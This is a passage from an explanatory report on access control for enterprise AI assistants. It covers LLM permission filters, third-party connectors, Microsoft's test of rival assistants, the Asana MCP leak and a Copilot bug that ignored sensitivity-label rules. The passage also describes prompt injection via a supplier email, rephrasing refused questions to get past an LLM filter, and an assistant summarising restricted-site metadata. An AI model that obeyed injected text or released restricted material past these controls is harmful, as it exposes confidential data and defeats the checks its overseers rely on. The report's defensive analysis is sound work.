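A permission filter can withhold a document's contents and still reveal that the document exists. When a user with limited access asked AC-RAG for the treatment plan of a patient called Lisa Nguyen, the prototype replied that it had no access to the plan and suggested asking user1, who did. This reply helps a nurse who needs the plan, but it also confirms to anyone else that the system holds a record for Lisa Nguyen, which a hospital would normally keep confidential. Similarly, if a company's assistant tells an employee that the plan to close a particular office is restricted, the employee learns that such a plan exists.

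Bodea and colleagues use the term "membership inference" for attempts to find out whether a knowledge base contains a particular item. A refusal could reveal this, and so could an unusually short list of results. An assistant can avoid the most obvious leak by giving the same reply whether a document is forbidden or doesn't exist. But then the employee doesn't learn whom to ask, and may conclude that nobody has written the document. Chen and Taipalus make the warning about restricted access optional. An organisation could reasonably show it for engineering manuals and hide it for HR and legal files.

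### Using a language model as the filter

Access lists and roles take work to maintain, so some developers have tried letting a language model decide what each person may see. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tests one such system. An administrator describes each role in ordinary language. When a user asks a question, a model works out which roles might properly ask it and blocks the question if the user's role is not among them. Otherwise, the system adds the user's role to the search query to steer retrieval towards suitable passages. After the model writes an answer, another component checks it against the retrieved text, and the first model judges whether the user's role should see it.

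Lacking public data on company permissions, Lorenzo and colleagues tested ARBITER using the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons, in which each class of character can cast only certain spells. The documents were 603 spell descriptions, and a "wizard" was supposed to learn only about wizards' spells. The 389 test questions included 261 that ARBITER should block and 128 that it should allow. With the best of four small models, ARBITER had 85% accuracy and an F1 score of 89%. F1 combines precision, the share of blocked questions that deserved blocking, with recall, the share of forbidden questions that ARBITER blocked.

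The precision and recall that Lorenzo and colleagues report imply that ARBITER let through about 23 of the 261 forbidden questions and blocked about 35 of the 128 permitted ones. The scores look good partly because two-thirds of the questions were forbidden. A filter that refused everything would have had an F1 score of 80%.

A conventional filter, which matched the user's role to the tags on each spell, scored 91% for accuracy and 93% for F1. It made mistakes partly because the search missed some spells and partly because the model answered from its memory of Dungeons & Dragons. A model is unlikely to have memorised a company's payroll, so the comparison probably understates the advantage of a conventional filter on private files.

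Larger models would probably make fewer mistakes than those tested, which had at most 14 billion parameters where the paper gives a size. But a language model would still be guessing at a decision that an access list records. If only some finance analysts may read the takeover file, a description of the finance role doesn't show which ones. A user can also rephrase a refused question. If each version had an independent 9% chance of getting through, roughly ARBITER's error rate, someone who tried ten versions would have about a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. The wording of a question or passage can also influence the filter's decision, because the filter is itself a language model. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues for "deterministic and provable enforcement" instead, and Lorenzo and colleagues accept that their system may not be good enough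 where an organisation needs absolute guarantees.

Such a filter is much safer as an addition to the access list. If the system shows a passage only when both the list and the model approve, the model can remove passages from R(u) but never add any. Its mistakes can then hide results from the employee but expose nothing new. It may also block passages that the list wrongly allows, such as those in a bonus spreadsheet that somebody accidentally shared with the whole company. But it adds a delay, which Lorenzo and colleagues did not measure, and at ARBITER's error rate it would block more than a quarter of legitimate questions. An organisation might therefore prefer to apply it only to subjects such as pay and redundancies.

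### What a perfect filter leaves open

Even if the index has every access list right, applies group changes immediately and checks each step through the graph, it will still give the purchasing manager's assistant the supplier's email, because the manager is allowed to read it. The permission check would not block the email for containing a hidden instruction. Other filters look for suspicious content, but Xu and colleagues point out that many of them rely on malicious text looking unusual, and are less effective against fluent text that fits in with the surrounding documents. They also find that 42 of the 64 studies mainly about attacks concern material that an attacker plants before retrieval, while only 4 of the 56 studies mainly about defences protect the stored documents at that stage.

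The filter would also retrieve the memo about replacing the supplier, because it checks only the permissions of the person asking. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* proposes a stricter rule that all intended recipients of an answer must be allowed to read everything that goes into it. To apply that rule during retrieval, the system would need to know who will read the briefing, but the manager may not decide to forward it until after the assistant has written it.

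## What changes when another company's assistant connects to the data?

The purchasing manager's company may keep its files in Microsoft 365 but buy its assistant from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The assistant needs a connector, which is software that fetches data from another company's service. SharePoint still holds the access lists, but the assistant's provider requests the files, processes them and sometimes stores copies.

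### How a connector gets its access

To connect Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to Microsoft 365, an administrator first approves the connector for the organisation. The manager then signs in through Microsoft, so Anthropic never sees the password. Microsoft issues a token, a piece of data that lets a program act on the manager's behalf. When the manager asks about the supplier, Claude requests a search, and Anthropic's server sends the request to Microsoft with the token. Microsoft checks what the manager may open and returns matching material, which enters Claude's context. According to Anthropic, an access token typically lasts 60 to 90 minutes but renews automatically, and by default the connection lapses only after 90 days without use.

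This is delegated access, the pattern that Copilot follows. The connector is also limited to the permissions that the administrator approved. If P is the material those permissions cover, the connector can reach only what is in both P and R(u). An administrator can keep the assistant out of email by withholding the mail permission, even though the manager can read email.

Limiting the connector to particular SharePoint sites is harder. Microsoft's Sites.Selected permission does this, but Claude's connector doesn't support it because the underlying search covers the whole organisation. ChatGPT's live SharePoint search doesn't support it either. OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* tells administrators to list the permitted sites in ChatGPT instead. OpenAI enforces that list, so the organisation relies on OpenAI's software to leave out material that Microsoft would let it read.

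The organisation's sign-in rules apply only partly, because every request after the first sign-in comes from the assistant company's servers. Anthropic found in its own tests that a rule admitting only the office network blocks the connector for everyone, so the organisation has to exempt Anthropic's IP addresses. A rule that requires a company-approved device checks only the device used to connect, so someone who connected on a managed laptop could later ask questions from a home computer.

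An employee may also link a work account to a private subscription. Anthropic has a setting that stops this, but the organisation must turn it on. OpenAI has a similar restriction for enterprise customers. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, customers have to request it from the support team, and it doesn't disconnect existing links.

OpenAI keeps access tokens out of the text given to the model. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) points out that this makes the tokens harder to steal through prompt injection. An injected instruction could still make the model request a search.

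### Synced and live connectors

Claude's Microsoft 365 connector is a live connector, which queries the data source at the time of the request. Microsoft calls this "federated" access. A synced connector copies the content into the assistant company's own index beforehand and searches the copy. According to *Gemini Enterprise*, a configuration guide on Google's developer forum, a synced index lets Google's assistant answer faster than live queries do and mix results from several sources. Live queries keep each source's results separate, but they always use current data.

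The two designs also differ in who checks permissions. With a live connector, Microsoft checks each request against the current access lists. With a synced connector, the company that provides the assistant checks requests against its own copy of the lists, which may be out of date.

Suppose a synced connector updates once a day at 17:00. At 9:00 on Tuesday, the purchasing manager changes jobs and an administrator removes their access to the supplier's folder. If the manager asks about the supplier at 9:05 through a live connector, Microsoft applies the new access list and returns nothing from the folder. The manager's token may still be valid, but it doesn't determine which files they can open.

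If the manager asks through the synced connector at 13:00, the index still has Monday's access list and text. The assistant can quote the contract, but not a clause added on Tuesday morning. The index stays out of date until the sync at 17:00, eight hours after the administrator withdrew access.

If a connector syncs every T hours, a withdrawn permission stays in effect for up to T hours (T/2 on average), plus the time the sync takes. OpenAI's synced connectors updated hourly, so the manager would have lost access by about 10:00. A failed sync would leave the old permissions in place for longer.

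A sync may also update files without updating group memberships. Google Cloud's *Set up a Microsoft SharePoint data store* states that real-time sync covers documents but not identity data. If the administrator had removed the manager from a group instead of editing the folder's access list, the manager could have kept the old access until a separate identity sync.

Withdrawing access doesn't remove earlier answers under either design. Anthropic stores what the connector returned as part of the chat, where the person who asked can see it. OpenAI treats retrieved passages like other chat input and applies the organisation's retention settings. At 9:05 the manager can no longer fetch the contract, but can scroll back to last week's summary of it.

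OpenAI retired administrator-managed synced connectors on 16 October 2026 and directed customers to live connections for SharePoint, Google Drive and Teams, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. As of July 2026, Google Cloud documented both live search and copying as options for SharePoint. Live access is the better default for confidential files because a slower answer usually does less harm than an outdated permission. However, it still sends the retrieved passages, and sometimes file names, to the company that provides the assistant.

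### Whose rights the connector uses

A synced connector has to copy files for many employees, so it often uses app-only access instead of one person's rights. Office 365 IT Pros' *ChatGPT Enterprise Connects to SharePoint Online* (2025) concluded that ChatGPT's synced connector appeared to use app-only permissions to read every SharePoint site and file. OpenAI's *Microsoft Teams app with admin-managed sync in ChatGPT*, written before the retirement, lists permissions to read all chat and channel messages. One administrator could approve these permissions for the whole organisation and choose which conversations to copy. OpenAI's software had to determine which employees could see each message.

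Connecting another company's assistant requires matching people across two systems. Office 365 IT Pros noted that this is a weak point in the SharePoint connector because Microsoft 365 doesn't require an employee's sign-in name to match their main email address. A mismatch would most likely hide files from someone allowed to read them, but it could expose files if the software matched an address to the wrong person.

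Google's synced connector needs even broader rights. Google Cloud's *Connect Microsoft SharePoint Online with data ingestion* requires full control of all or selected SharePoint sites, and acknowledges that this "might seem like an excessive permission". According to Google, the connector needs SharePoint's groups and role assignments to copy the access lists, and the ordinary read permission doesn't reveal them. The organisation must therefore issue a credential that can do much more than read, just to reproduce its limits on who can read what. Restricting the credential to selected sites reduces the damage if someone steals it.

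Live connectors avoid these app-only grants, but the administrator's consent is still broad. Anthropic's *Microsoft 365* explains that a single approval covers every member of the organisation. The request has eight permissions preselected, covering mail, calendars, files, sites, chats and meetings. The administrator can only accept or reject the whole request on Microsoft's consent screen. OpenAI lets administrators trim the request beforehand, but to remove a required permission they must first disable every action that depends on it.

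Such consent doesn't let an ordinary employee read anything new. But in *Privileged Accounts and the Claude M365 Connector*, ad-cloud-sec argues that Anthropic's assurance that users can't reach other people's private files or emails doesn't hold when the person signing in has an administrative role. Administrators can reduce this risk by connecting the assistant to an ordinary account and using their privileged account only for administration.

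The greatest change comes when several people share one connection. Organisations often create a service account, an account for a program instead of a person, so that employees don't each have to sign in. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced shared connections for teams, along with a version of ChatGPT that colleagues can message in Slack or Microsoft Teams. In both cases, ChatGPT searches R(c), everything the connected account c has the right to read, no matter who asks.

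If an administrator connects the assistant through a finance director's account and a team of six shares that connection, all six could receive answers drawn from payroll files that only the director may open. Live checking doesn't prevent this, because Microsoft checks the director's rights each time instead of those of the person asking. Removing one member's access to a folder doesn't help either, since the director's account can still open it. Microsoft's log would also show the director's account as the reader, so investigators would need the assistant's log to find out who asked.

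A safer arrangement is a dedicated account that can open only what every one of the six members may open. The administrator has to recheck the account's permissions whenever somebody joins the team or changes jobs. Claude's Microsoft 365 connector prevents one form of the problem, because it works only for a signed-in user and doesn't accept a program's own identity.

### Microsoft's test of its competitors

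Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* compares Copilot with ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise on SharePoint files, using tests from 18 May 2026. The testers gave each assistant a link to a file and asked for a summary under different conditions. Some files had a sensitivity label, a tag such as "Confidential" that can trigger rules or encryption. For some, Microsoft also set an exclusion rule, which keeps chosen material from the assistant even though the user is allowed to open it.

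| Condition of the file | Copilot | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User may not open it | Refused | Refused* | Refused* | Refused |
| User may open it; no label or sensitive data | Read | Read* | Read* | Read |
| Labelled, not encrypted; rule blocks Copilot | Blocked | Read | Read | Read |
| Encrypted; user may open it | Read | Not decrypted | Not decrypted | Not decrypted |
| Encrypted; rule blocks Copilot | Blocked | Not decrypted | Not decrypted | Showed a preview |
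| Encrypted, extraction barred; open in Excel | Blocked | Summarised | Not applicable | Summarised |
| Restricted site; user outside permitted groups | Refused | Refused | Refused | Summary from search metadata |

*With a synced connector, the result reflects permissions at the last sync.

Microsoft tested its competitors against its own controls, and it sells the product that did best. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Takes Aim at ChatGPT* (2026) had already described Microsoft's campaign against ChatGPT under the slogan "not all AI is built for work", and Microsoft advertises Copilot through comparisons with the same three rivals. The test didn't include the reverse case, such as Copilot reading files from Google Drive under Google's controls. Microsoft reports one outcome for each condition and doesn't say how many trials it ran.

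Ordinary permissions held in all four products. This is good evidence that connectors are basically safe, because Microsoft had no reason to favor its rivals. With a live connector, though, Microsoft's service checks the permissions, so a refusal is weak evidence about the rival's software. Microsoft doesn't say whether it used live or synced connectors for ChatGPT and Gemini. It also didn't withdraw access and ask again, so its warning about outdated permissions is based on how synced connectors work, not on a measurement.

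The exclusion rule produced the clearest difference. Copilot refused the labelled, unencrypted file, while all three rivals read it. Microsoft describes the rivals' behaviour as a failure to honour the policy, but the testers had configured the rule to block processing by Copilot. The result shows that administrators can't rely on such a rule to keep a file from other companies' assistants.

Claude failed to decrypt an encrypted file that the user could open, but showed a preview of another to which Microsoft had added a rule against Copilot. This is odd, because a rule that has no effect on Claude shouldn't make a file easier for Claude to read. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference. The two files may have differed in some other way, or Claude's behaviour may vary between attempts.

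In the Excel case, the ChatGPT and Claude add-ins, which run inside Excel, summarised the open file although its label barred extraction. The case did not involve SharePoint connectors, so an organisation that blocks those connectors still has to decide which add-ins to allow.

On the restricted site, Claude told a user outside the permitted groups that it had found the file and summarized it at a high level from search metadata, such as a title or snippet. Claude's connector keeps no copy of SharePoint's files, so the metadata almost certainly came from Microsoft's own search service, which appears to have released it to Claude even though the user shouldn't have seen it.

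OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't appear to have responded publicly to the test, but Anthropic's security guide conflicts with its result. The guide states that delegated permissions "inherently respect" Microsoft 365's data loss prevention policies, which include the exclusion rule. That may be true of limits that Microsoft enforces before it releases a file, but it isn't true of a rule that operates inside Copilot. For such a rule, Microsoft's observation is stronger evidence than Anthropic's general assurance.

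Part of the test is out of date because, according to OpenAI's current documentation, administrators can now exclude SharePoint files from ChatGPT by sensitivity label. In June, Donthini (2026) announced a similar control for Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, in *Rovo Enhances SharePoint & OneDrive Connector with Sensitivity Label Blocking*. In both products, administrators have to enter the labels in the assistant's own settings, so an organisation with three assistants may have to maintain its exclusions in three places. It can check each assistant's exclusions by labelling a harmless test file and asking that assistant to summarise it.

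### Asana's leak between customers

A connector can also expose data to people at another organisation. On 1 May 2025, Asana, which sells project-management software, released a server that let outside assistants query its customers' projects. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* gives ChatGPT and Copilot as examples of these assistants. The server used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to tools and data.

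On 4 June Asana discovered a flaw in the server's logic that could show one organisation's data to users at another. It took the server offline 34 days after the release, according to BeyondMachines' *Asana reports logic flaw in AI integration feature exposing customer data*. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert Asana MCP Server Data Exposure Incident* (2025) reports that no outside attacker caused the exposure and that Asana estimated about 1,000 customers were affected. The data at risk included task details, comments and uploaded files.

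These accounts describe possible exposure but don't give the number of customers whose data someone else actually saw. Asana let customers request logs to investigate and promised a post-mortem to those who asked. In a notice quoted by the security company UpGuard, Asana also asked customers to review what they had recently obtained through the server and "immediately delete any data that does not belong to your organization". It therefore relied partly on the recipients to find and remove the leaked material.

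No customer could have prevented this by correcting its access lists, because the fault was in the software that separated customers from one another. Other companies guard against the same failure. Anthropic, for instance, checks an identifier for the user's organisation in every token. A customer can't easily verify such safeguards from outside, but it can limit the data that would be exposed if they failed. According to Security Boulevard, the exposure was limited to information that the server's users had permission to access. A customer that had connected a few employees with narrow access therefore risked exposing much less than one that had connected an administrator.

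## Can labels and exclusion rules keep chosen material away from the assistant?

The purchasing manager needs the memo about replacing the supplier, so removing their permission to open it isn't a solution. But the company may still want to keep the memo out of what Copilot writes for them. To do that, the company has to make the assistant's read scope smaller than R(u), everything the manager may open. Some of Microsoft's controls for this apply to single files and emails, and others to whole SharePoint sites.

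### Labels, encryption and exclusion rules

A sensitivity label does not by itself keep anything from the assistant. Microsoft explains that an organisation can apply labels without protection settings, just to show how sensitive its material is. If the memo has a plain "Confidential" label, Copilot can still summarise it, and displays the label with the answer. If the manager uses Copilot in Word to draft a document from the memo, the draft automatically inherits the memo's label, or the highest-ranking label if there are several sources. The manager can replace the inherited label afterwards.

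A label can also encrypt a file and give each reader specific rights. The VIEW right lets a person read the text, and the EXTRACT right lets them copy it. Copilot returns text from the file only if the person asking has both. If the manager has only VIEW, Copilot can link to the memo but won't summarise it, and doesn't work in Word while the memo is open. The manager can't copy text from the memo either, which makes it harder to write a negotiating plan.

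Encryption doesn't always withhold the EXTRACT right, because the default permission level for an encrypting label, Editor, includes it. Microsoft also gives EXTRACT to whoever applies the encryption, so Copilot can always return material to the employee who encrypted it.

An exclusion rule suits the memo better because it restricts Copilot without changing the manager's own rights. An administrator creates a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that lists certain labels, and Copilot checks an item's label before using its content. If the label is on the list, Copilot can cite the item in its answer but can't use its text. The citation can still reveal what the item is about if the file has a name like "Replacing our supplier".

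The rules don't cover calendar invitations or any email sent before 1 January 2025, and a change to a rule can take four hours to reach Copilot. The rules originally applied only to files in SharePoint and OneDrive, because the software looked up each label through the file's online address. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that Word, Excel and PowerPoint would supply the label directly, which extends the rules to files on an employee's computer. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* describes a separate rule that lets administrators exclude email from outside the organisation.

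### Hiding a site or closing it

Restricted Content Discovery hides a whole SharePoint site from Copilot and from organisation-wide search. The search index has to record the change first, which can take more than a week for a site with over 500,000 items. Permissions stay the same, according to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*. Employees can still open the files or find them by searching within the site, and Copilot can still summarise a document that is open in Word. The control isn't available for OneDrive. Microsoft warns that hiding too many sites makes Copilot's answers less accurate and complete.

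Until recently, hiding a site from Copilot did not hide files the user had recently worked with. In Microsoft's test of May 2026, Copilot could find these files but no others on the hidden site. Hiding the memo's site would therefore have done little to stop Copilot from finding the memo for the purchasing manager, who reads it regularly. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would remove this exception by late September, along with the Copilot buttons on hidden sites.

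Restricted Access Control closes a site to people outside chosen groups. According to Collab365's *SharePoint can now lock sites to specific groups*, an administrator can name up to ten groups, and a person must belong to one of them and also have permission to open the site or its content. This control reduces R(u) itself for people outside the groups, but changes nothing for members or their assistants. If the manager belongs to a permitted group, the memo can still appear in the briefing.

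Collab365 says outsiders can't see a closed site in search or Copilot, though Claude's summary from search metadata suggests some details can still leak.

Microsoft is also withdrawing Restricted SharePoint Search, which turns off organisation-wide search except for up to 100 sites that administrators choose. An update to Directions on Microsoft (2024) reports that Microsoft blocked new deployments from 31 July 2026 and will retire the feature by 31 January 2027. Customers have to move to its replacement, Restricted Content Discovery. The 100-site limit was restrictive for a large organisation, but it kept hidden any site that administrators forgot, whereas the replacement leaves such a site searchable.

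### The Copilot Chat failure of January 2026

Exclusion rules for labelled email were still new when they failed. Microsoft (2025) had scheduled their release for June to September 2025. Customers first reported on 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat was summarising emails the rules should have blocked, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). In advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The fault does not appear to have affected other folders.

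According to a log of Microsoft's alerts seen by The Stack, the company found the error and started deploying a patch within three hours of logging the problem, but 13 days after the first reports. In the first alert, Microsoft said only that Copilot Chat was "improperly summarizing email messages" and didn't mention labels or rules. The alert attracted little attention until BleepingComputer, a technology news site, covered it two weeks later. On 19 February Microsoft was still waiting for the fix to reach some customers. It later told The Stack that it had deployed an update worldwide.

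Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* (2026) suggests that Microsoft hurried the fix only after the press noticed. But the log shows that the patch came before the coverage, which is evidence against this, at least for the start of the work.

Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls this defence technically true but beside the point, because the rules were meant to stop the AI from processing the emails, not users from reading them. TechRepublic has the better argument. An exclusion rule matters only for material the user can already open, so Microsoft's defence would apply to any failure of such a rule, however serious. Organisations use these rules because they are concerned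 about where text can end up once the assistant has read it.

Microsoft also maintained that its data protection policies "remained intact". The settings may have been unchanged, but Copilot wasn't applying them. Microsoft acknowledged in a notice to administrators that Copilot was summarising messages despite a label and a DLP policy (quoted in Willing, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*).

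The direct harm was probably limited, because Copilot was showing people emails they had written themselves, although replies often quote other people's messages. The notice also appeared on a support site for NHS staff in England. The NHS told the BBC that the fault had not exposed patient information and that the emails' contents would have stayed with the people who wrote them, according to GMX's *Microsoft acknowledges its AI-powered workplace assistant mistakenly accessed and summarised confidential emails*.

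Ordinary label encryption would not have been a reliable backup. Employees who encrypt their own emails keep the EXTRACT right, so Copilot can return the text to them. Restricted Content Discovery would not have helped either, because it covers SharePoint sites, not mailboxes. For much of this mail, the exclusion rule was the only control.

Microsoft did not disclose how many customers the fault affected. It also did not answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had crossed internal boundaries or left any organisation. The fault may have begun on 21 January, or customers may only have noticed it then. Office 365 IT Pros called for a post-incident report explaining whether the error had always existed or came from a recent change, but Microsoft doesn't appear to have published one. If the error had always existed, Copilot could have been summarising labelled mail in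 those folders since the rules first became available.

### Missing and incorrect labels

An exclusion rule depends on somebody labelling the item correctly, because it doesn't examine the text of a stored file. In Microsoft's test, Copilot read an unlabelled file containing sensitive information that DLP software can recognise, such as card numbers. Administrators can make Copilot refuse a request that contains such information, but that rule checks only what the employee types.

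The available figures suggest that most material has no label. Cyera, a data security company that has assessed hundreds of organisations, reports in *Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* that 97% of sensitive data has no label and that 83% of existing labels are wrong or too low. If that error rate also applies to labels on sensitive data, only about 0.5% of sensitive data has a correct label. Cyera also reports that roughly 40% of the file types organisations use, including CSV files and images, can't carry a label, though the share of files may differ.

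EPC Group, a consultancy, found in more than 700 audits that an average of 12% of content had labels, rising to 35–45% at organisations that apply labels automatically. Its figure covers all content, much of which doesn't need protection, so it isn't directly comparable with Cyera's. Both companies stand to gain from showing that labelling is poor, and their customers may have had worse problems than most. Even so, the true figures would have to be very different for a rule based on labels to cover most sensitive files.

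Automatic labelling is the main remedy. Microsoft's *Verify Data Protection Readiness for AI Workloads* recommends giving new documents a default label and using software to find and label sensitive existing files. Administrators can also set a default label for a SharePoint library. Until 2026 this applied only to added or updated files, but ESPC's *Stickers, peeled, then auto-applied* (2026) reports that it now also covers files already in the library. A library default is quick to apply but crude. If the library holds the supplier memo and 500 routine delivery notes, a "Highly Confidential" default could keep Copilot from using any of them, while a "General" default could leave the memo available.

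### The same label in different applications

A correct label can have different effects depending on where the employee uses Copilot, and some have no effect. If the manager's colleagues discuss the supplier in a Teams channel belonging to a team labelled "Confidential", Copilot treats the discussion as unlabelled, because labels on teams and sites don't pass to the messages and files inside them. A file on a site labelled "Highly Confidential" also needs its own label before an exclusion rule can block it. Copilot doesn't recognise the labels that protect Teams chats and meetings, or labels applied by other organisations, so a "Confidential" label that the supplier put on its price list has no effect.

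Microsoft documents exceptions for particular products too. Copilot in the Edge browser can use encrypted text from the open tab even if the reader lacks EXTRACT, unless the organisation also uses DLP in Edge. Exclusion rules don't apply to Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions in Teams channels. Other companies' assistants may not apply Microsoft's exclusion rules either, as Microsoft found in a test.

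Another label setting stops Word, Excel and PowerPoint from sending a file's content to online services for analysis, including Copilot. Administrators can turn it on only through PowerShell. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) describes it as useful for sensitive files scattered across many sites, but warns that it also disables features such as text predictions and some DLP checks in Outlook. Willing quotes Microsoft documentation, apparently about this setting, stating that files it blocks in Office apps remain available to Copilot in Teams and Copilot Chat. Microsoft has since extended the setting to more services. Microsoft's *Use sensitivity labels to block all connected experiences that analyze content* (2026) listed this change as launched in October, but the description still refers only to Word, Excel and PowerPoint. An administrator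 who tests the label in Word could wrongly conclude that it protects the file everywhere.

### Checking that a rule works

Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, recommends testing how Copilot handles confidential emails and documents. Office 365 IT Pros tested this by sending a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. The rule worked by then, although the reply confirmed that the email existed. The same test on Sent Items and Drafts in January would probably have revealed the fault. An organisation should repeat such tests regularly, in every folder and application that matters, because Microsoft can change the software without the customer changing a setting.

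Audit logs can reveal failures that a test misses. Microsoft 365 automatically records who used Copilot, when and in which application. According to Microsoft, each record also lists the files and emails that Copilot accessed, their label IDs, any policy that blocked access, and whether the access succeeded. To check an exclusion rule, an administrator can search for and investigate any successful reads of items whose labels should have blocked them.

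The log doesn't contain the text of the request or the answer, so investigators have to retrieve that with other tools. It also doesn't record when Copilot in Teams refers to a meeting transcript. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a fault that could leave a file's name out of the log even though Copilot had used the file's contents. Microsoft fixed the fault, which Zack Korman made public that August, but a log from before the fix may omit the memo even if Copilot read it.

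Searching the log by label also misses unlabelled files. If nobody labelled the memo, its record has no label ID, so an administrator would have to know the file's name to find it among the delivery notes.

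## How do summaries and drafts pass information to the wrong people?

Permission filters, labels and exclusion rules limit what Copilot may read for the purchasing manager, but other people often read what Copilot writes for the manager. A reply goes to the supplier, a briefing goes to colleagues, and anyone who can open a shared folder can read a summary saved there. Copilot draws on R(u), everything the manager may open, while these other readers may have access to much less.

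### Using only what every reader may open

Bhatt and colleagues propose a participant-aware rule that would limit the assistant to passages that every reader may open. If W is the group of readers and R(w) is the set of passages that reader w may open, the assistant may use only the intersection of R(w) over all w in W.

Suppose the manager asks for a briefing that they and two colleagues will read. The manager can open documents A, B and C, one colleague can open B, C and D, and the other can open only C. Permission inheritance would let the assistant use A, B and C. The participant-aware rule would let it use only C, because that is the only document all three can open.

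The group includes everyone copied on an email, or everyone with permission to read a shared document, even if they never do. If a passage fails the check, an assistant that only drafts may ask the manager for explicit consent to use it, but one that sends mail without review has to leave it out.

The rule can't cover people the manager later forwards the briefing to. It also makes the assistant less useful, because each extra reader can only shrink the set of passages it may use. If each of five readers could open 80% of the relevant passages, and their permissions were unrelated, only about 33% of the passages would be open to all five. Colleagues on the same project usually have far more access in common. If a supplier is one of the readers, however, the assistant can use little beyond the emails the two sides have already exchanged, because a supplier has little or no access to the company's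 files. Bhatt and colleagues don't measure how much useful material their rule removes.

### Models trained on company files

Some companies fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on their own documents. The model can then reveal information from those documents without retrieving anything, so a retrieval filter can't prevent the leak. Bhatt and colleagues therefore extend their rule to fine-tuned models, allowing a person to use one only if they may read every document in its training data.

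A company must therefore choose between giving a model more users and training it on more documents. A model for the whole company can learn only from documents that everyone may open. Adding restricted HR files would make it better at HR questions, but most of the staff could then no longer use it.

Microsoft applies the idea in Copilot Tuning, its service for fine-tuning models on company data. For each distinct access list, the method collects the documents that everyone on the list may read, then adds anyone else who may read all of them. It then picks the combination with the largest product of readers and documents. In an invented example, a model for 1,000 employees trained on 2,000 documents would score 2 million, while one for 50 engineers trained on 30,000 documents would score 1.5 million. The method would pick the first, although the engineers might gain more from the second.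 Administrators can avoid this by naming the intended users first.

If the supplier will read a draft, a model trained on internal files normally fails the test, and the assistant has to use a general one instead. The rule is also awkward when access changes. An engineer who loses access to one of the 30,000 documents should lose access to the whole model, because deleting a document doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

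### Summaries saved as new files

Suppose Copilot summarises the contract, the chat about late deliveries and the restricted memo about replacing the supplier, and the manager saves the summary on the project's SharePoint site. The new file inherits the site's access list instead of the memo's. Everyone on the project can now read the memo's main point, and their assistants can retrieve it. No permission check fails, because the software has no record that part of the summary came from a restricted file.

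Software could prevent this by applying the participant-aware rule in reverse, so that only people who may open all the sources can open the summary. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for the memory of AI agents, has a similar rule that anything an agent derives from older material may be used only where all of its inputs may be used. The design also records the sources of each derived item, and if the owner revokes a source, everything derived from it becomes invalid. The design uses this to deal with malicious sources, but a company could use the same mechanism when it restricts a memo to fewer readers.

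*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) attaches a set of permitted viewers to each item an agent remembers, and checks permissions on derived items too. An item's owner can share it with another audience, but the system keeps the audiences separate. If a manager has shared a fact with Ana and separately with Ben, the assistant may not mention it when both are present. This is sensible because each would otherwise learn that the other knows.

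These designs govern agents' memories, and strict inheritance would be impractical for ordinary office files, because a summary that used one message from the manager's mailbox would be closed to everyone who wasn't on that message. People also write summaries so that others don't need the sources. For example, a finance department may report total pay costs to all managers, although few of them may open the payroll file. Somebody therefore needs the authority to release a summary more widely, and has to judge whether it still reveals too much.

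### What an access list leaves out

People may properly receive the payroll total from a file they may not open. It can also be wrong to pass on a fact from a file that everyone may open. Suppose a colleague's calendar, which the whole team can see, shows a hospital appointment on Thursday morning. The participant-aware rule would let the assistant mention the hospital in the meeting agenda, since every reader may open the calendar entry. Most people would still think it wrong for the assistant to explain the colleague's absence that way.

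The theory of contextual integrity explains both cases. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) ties privacy to the norms of each setting, which determine what information people may gather there and how they may pass it on. The paper is about public surveillance, but researchers now use the theory to assess AI assistants.

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features of an information flow: the person the information concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which it is shared. All five must fit the norms of the setting. In the calendar example, the information concerns the colleague's health, and the colleague shared it so that nobody would book a meeting at that time. "Away until noon" respects those terms. Mentioning the hospital breaks them, though it might be proper in a message to an HR officer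 arranging sick leave.

An access list doesn't record these terms. Contextual integrity accounts for them but doesn't supply ready-made norms for software to apply. According to *Privacy Conductor*, researchers have expressed norms from legislation in formal logic and used surveys to find out what people consider appropriate. But many office norms are unwritten, so the assistant's model has to judge what belongs in a message.

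### How well models judge what belongs in a work message

Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on simulated office tasks in *CI-Work*. They started with 125 "seeds", each with a sender, a recipient and a task. They wrote 25 themselves and generated the rest with Gemini 3 Pro. They split the seeds equally among five directions of communication: upward to a superior, downward to staff, lateral between peers, diagonal across the organisation, and external.

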